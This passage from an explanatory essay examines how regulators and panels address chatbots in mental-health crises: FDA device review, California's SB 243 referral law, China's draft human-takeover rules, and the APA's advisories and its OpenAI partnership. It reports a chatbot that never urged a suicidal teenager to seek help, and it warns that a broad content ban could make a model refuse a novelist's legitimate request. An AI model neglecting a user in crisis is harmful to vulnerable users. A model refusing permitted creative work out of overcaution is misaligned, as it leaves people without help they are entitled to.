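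Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two-part scale in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. For general-purpose chatbots, that boundary matters more than anything else in the paper, and Covington notes that the FDA has not clarified it.

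The FDA plans to evaluate finished therapy devices, even those built on general-purpose models. The model's developer could volunteer information about the model, but the device's maker would have to show that the product was safe. OpenAI could therefore supply the model for an authorised device without the FDA approving the Model Spec. The FDA has not yet authorised any such chatbot. GAO reports that two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review, but the designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

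### California's crisis-protocol law

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general chatbot that remembers its users and comforts them could arguably qualify.

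Megan Garcia testified for the bill in Sacramento. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In September 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had never told Sewell to get help from a human, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult.

The bill changed considerably on its way through the legislature. Some of the main demands fared as follows.

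| Demand | Law as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Refer suicidal users to help | Required, as part of a protocol that the company must publish |
| Remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI | Required by default for users the company knows are minors |
| Stop chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged | Dropped |
| Have independent auditors check compliance | Dropped |
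| Report how often chatbots bring up suicide themselves | Dropped, though companies must report how many crisis referrals they make |
| Notify an adult when a child is suicidal | Not required |

Common Sense Media withdrew its support after late amendments. The demands that survived are mostly for things a company can add to its product, such as a notice or a published document. Those that were dropped would have made the company change how the product keeps people's attention, or let outsiders check its work. The number of referrals is also a weak measure of safety, because a company that reports 50,000 referrals may have reached nearly every suicidal user or missed half of them.

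### How the law constrains a policy

The law prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

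The referral rule easily complies with the law because it gives the sleepless user crisis contacts straight away. Whether the question rule complies depends on whether "dark thoughts" expresses suicidal ideation. If it does, a model that only asks what the user means gives the referral too late. If it doesn't, the model can ask first and give the contacts if the user confirms suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't define suicidal ideation, but it requires companies to measure it with "evidence-based methods", which gives clinicians some room to argue for a better test than a list of trigger words.

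A cautious company lawyer would probably show the contacts in both cases, since leaving out a hotline number is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than including an unnecessary one. The law doesn't require the model to deliver the notification, so the company could put a banner under the model's question. That would combine the two rules, but it would also resemble the pop-up that Clarkson objected to less than a month after Newsom signed the bill.

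A company that interpreted the ban on suicide content broadly might stop the model from helping other users, such as the novelist who wants help with a character's dark thoughts. Drafters would need to test scenarios from both users before deciding that their policy satisfied the law.

### A more detailed draft in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, addressed what should happen in a conversation in much more detail. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users, and gave the public about a month to comment.

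Under the draft, a service that detected a serious risk to a user's life or health would have to send a prepared reply that comforted the user, encouraged them to seek help and told them where to find it. If the user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

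The second requirement would have addressed Garcia's complaint that nobody told an adult. It would also require trained staff at three in the morning, and could put a teenager in danger if the guardian caused the distress. Some users might hide suicidal thoughts to avoid the call. The draft gave less help with the sleepless user, who has not explicitly mentioned suicide. The company would have to decide whether "dark thoughts" signalled a serious risk, and a prepared reply would leave little room to ask the user. A regulator can therefore write a much more specific rule than California's and still leave the ambiguous case to the company.

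### Advice from psychologists

An expert panel wrote the American Psychological Association's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, which asks developers to set healthy boundaries around simulated relationships and to design differently for teenagers and adults. A second advisory, published a week after the FDA meeting, covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for mental health. It warns against substituting them for a qualified professional and asks lawmakers to prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

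These demands are sensible. A developer could turn the ban on posing as a therapist into a rule and test it, but "healthy boundaries" is much harder to test. The advisories also present agreed recommendations without the kind of ratings a Delphi study produces, so a policy writer can't tell where the panel was divided.

The association also advises regulators. Its representative at the FDA meeting, Vaile Wright, asked for stronger evidence requirements and a public list of authorised mental health tools, so that people could tell these tools from products the FDA had never reviewed.

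In August 2026 the association announced a partnership with OpenAI on young people and AI, including how AI can support young people in moments of distress. The partners plan to write guides for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, and to hold meetings with teenagers and families. OpenAI describes most of this as future work. In its announcement, it doesn't commit to changing any particular rule, give funding terms or mention the advisories.

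The partnership could give psychologists access to the people who train the models, which an advisory can't. But if the association later praises ChatGPT's safeguards, or stays quiet about a failure, readers will wonder whether the partnership influenced it. Publishing the funding terms would help, as would giving the association a written right to criticise OpenAI's products.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition brings together a wider group. It held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities and put researchers into working groups with campaigners, journalists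 and funders.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) presents the result of the conference as a shared agenda. Better research might eventually show whether giving distressed people a hotline number drives them away. The coalition is less exposed to pressure from AI companies than a company-appointed adviser, but its partners have commitments too. One partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its representative, Dalia Hashad, told the conference that "we are in a public health emergency."

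### Are official panels better than company panels?

Government and professional panels are more open than the OpenAI Expert Council. The FDA published a transcript, heard 16 presentations from the public and gave the committee written comments before the meeting. By contrast, the public learned of the OpenAI council's objections to erotic chat from a newspaper.

The FDA also has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. It screened the finances of committee members and of their spouses, minor children and employers, and issued no waivers. It didn't formally screen the guest speakers but asked them to disclose their interests. Nicholas Jacobson, who presented a successful trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, disclosed interests in Therabot and in Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH.

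A public hearing is open to companies as well as patients, and companies have more reason to attend. At least six of the 16 presentations came from technology businesses. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, asked the committee to affirm that such wellness products can be low-risk. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research in effect answered this argument by warning that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, just as the council's doesn't bind OpenAI.

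Company panels are clearly faster than government processes. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT with clinicians' help and expanded its mental health guidance in October 2025, before the FDA committee had met. By the time the FDA asked its 26 questions the following August, OpenAI had released several more models. California passed a binding law in less than nine months, but correcting a badly worded sentence in it would require another bill, while a company can change an instruction to its model in an afternoon.

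Official rules work best as a minimum. A legislature can reasonably require every company to have a crisis protocol, publish it and let independent auditors test it, without choosing the model's words. Problems arise when a general rule makes one reply legally safer than another before anyone has compared them. California could reduce this problem by letting a chatbot ask one clarifying question before it gives a referral, as long as crisis contacts stay visible elsewhere on the screen. Clinicians and people who have been suicidal could help word that exception, and companies would then have less reason to choose the referral rule just to avoid a lawsuit.
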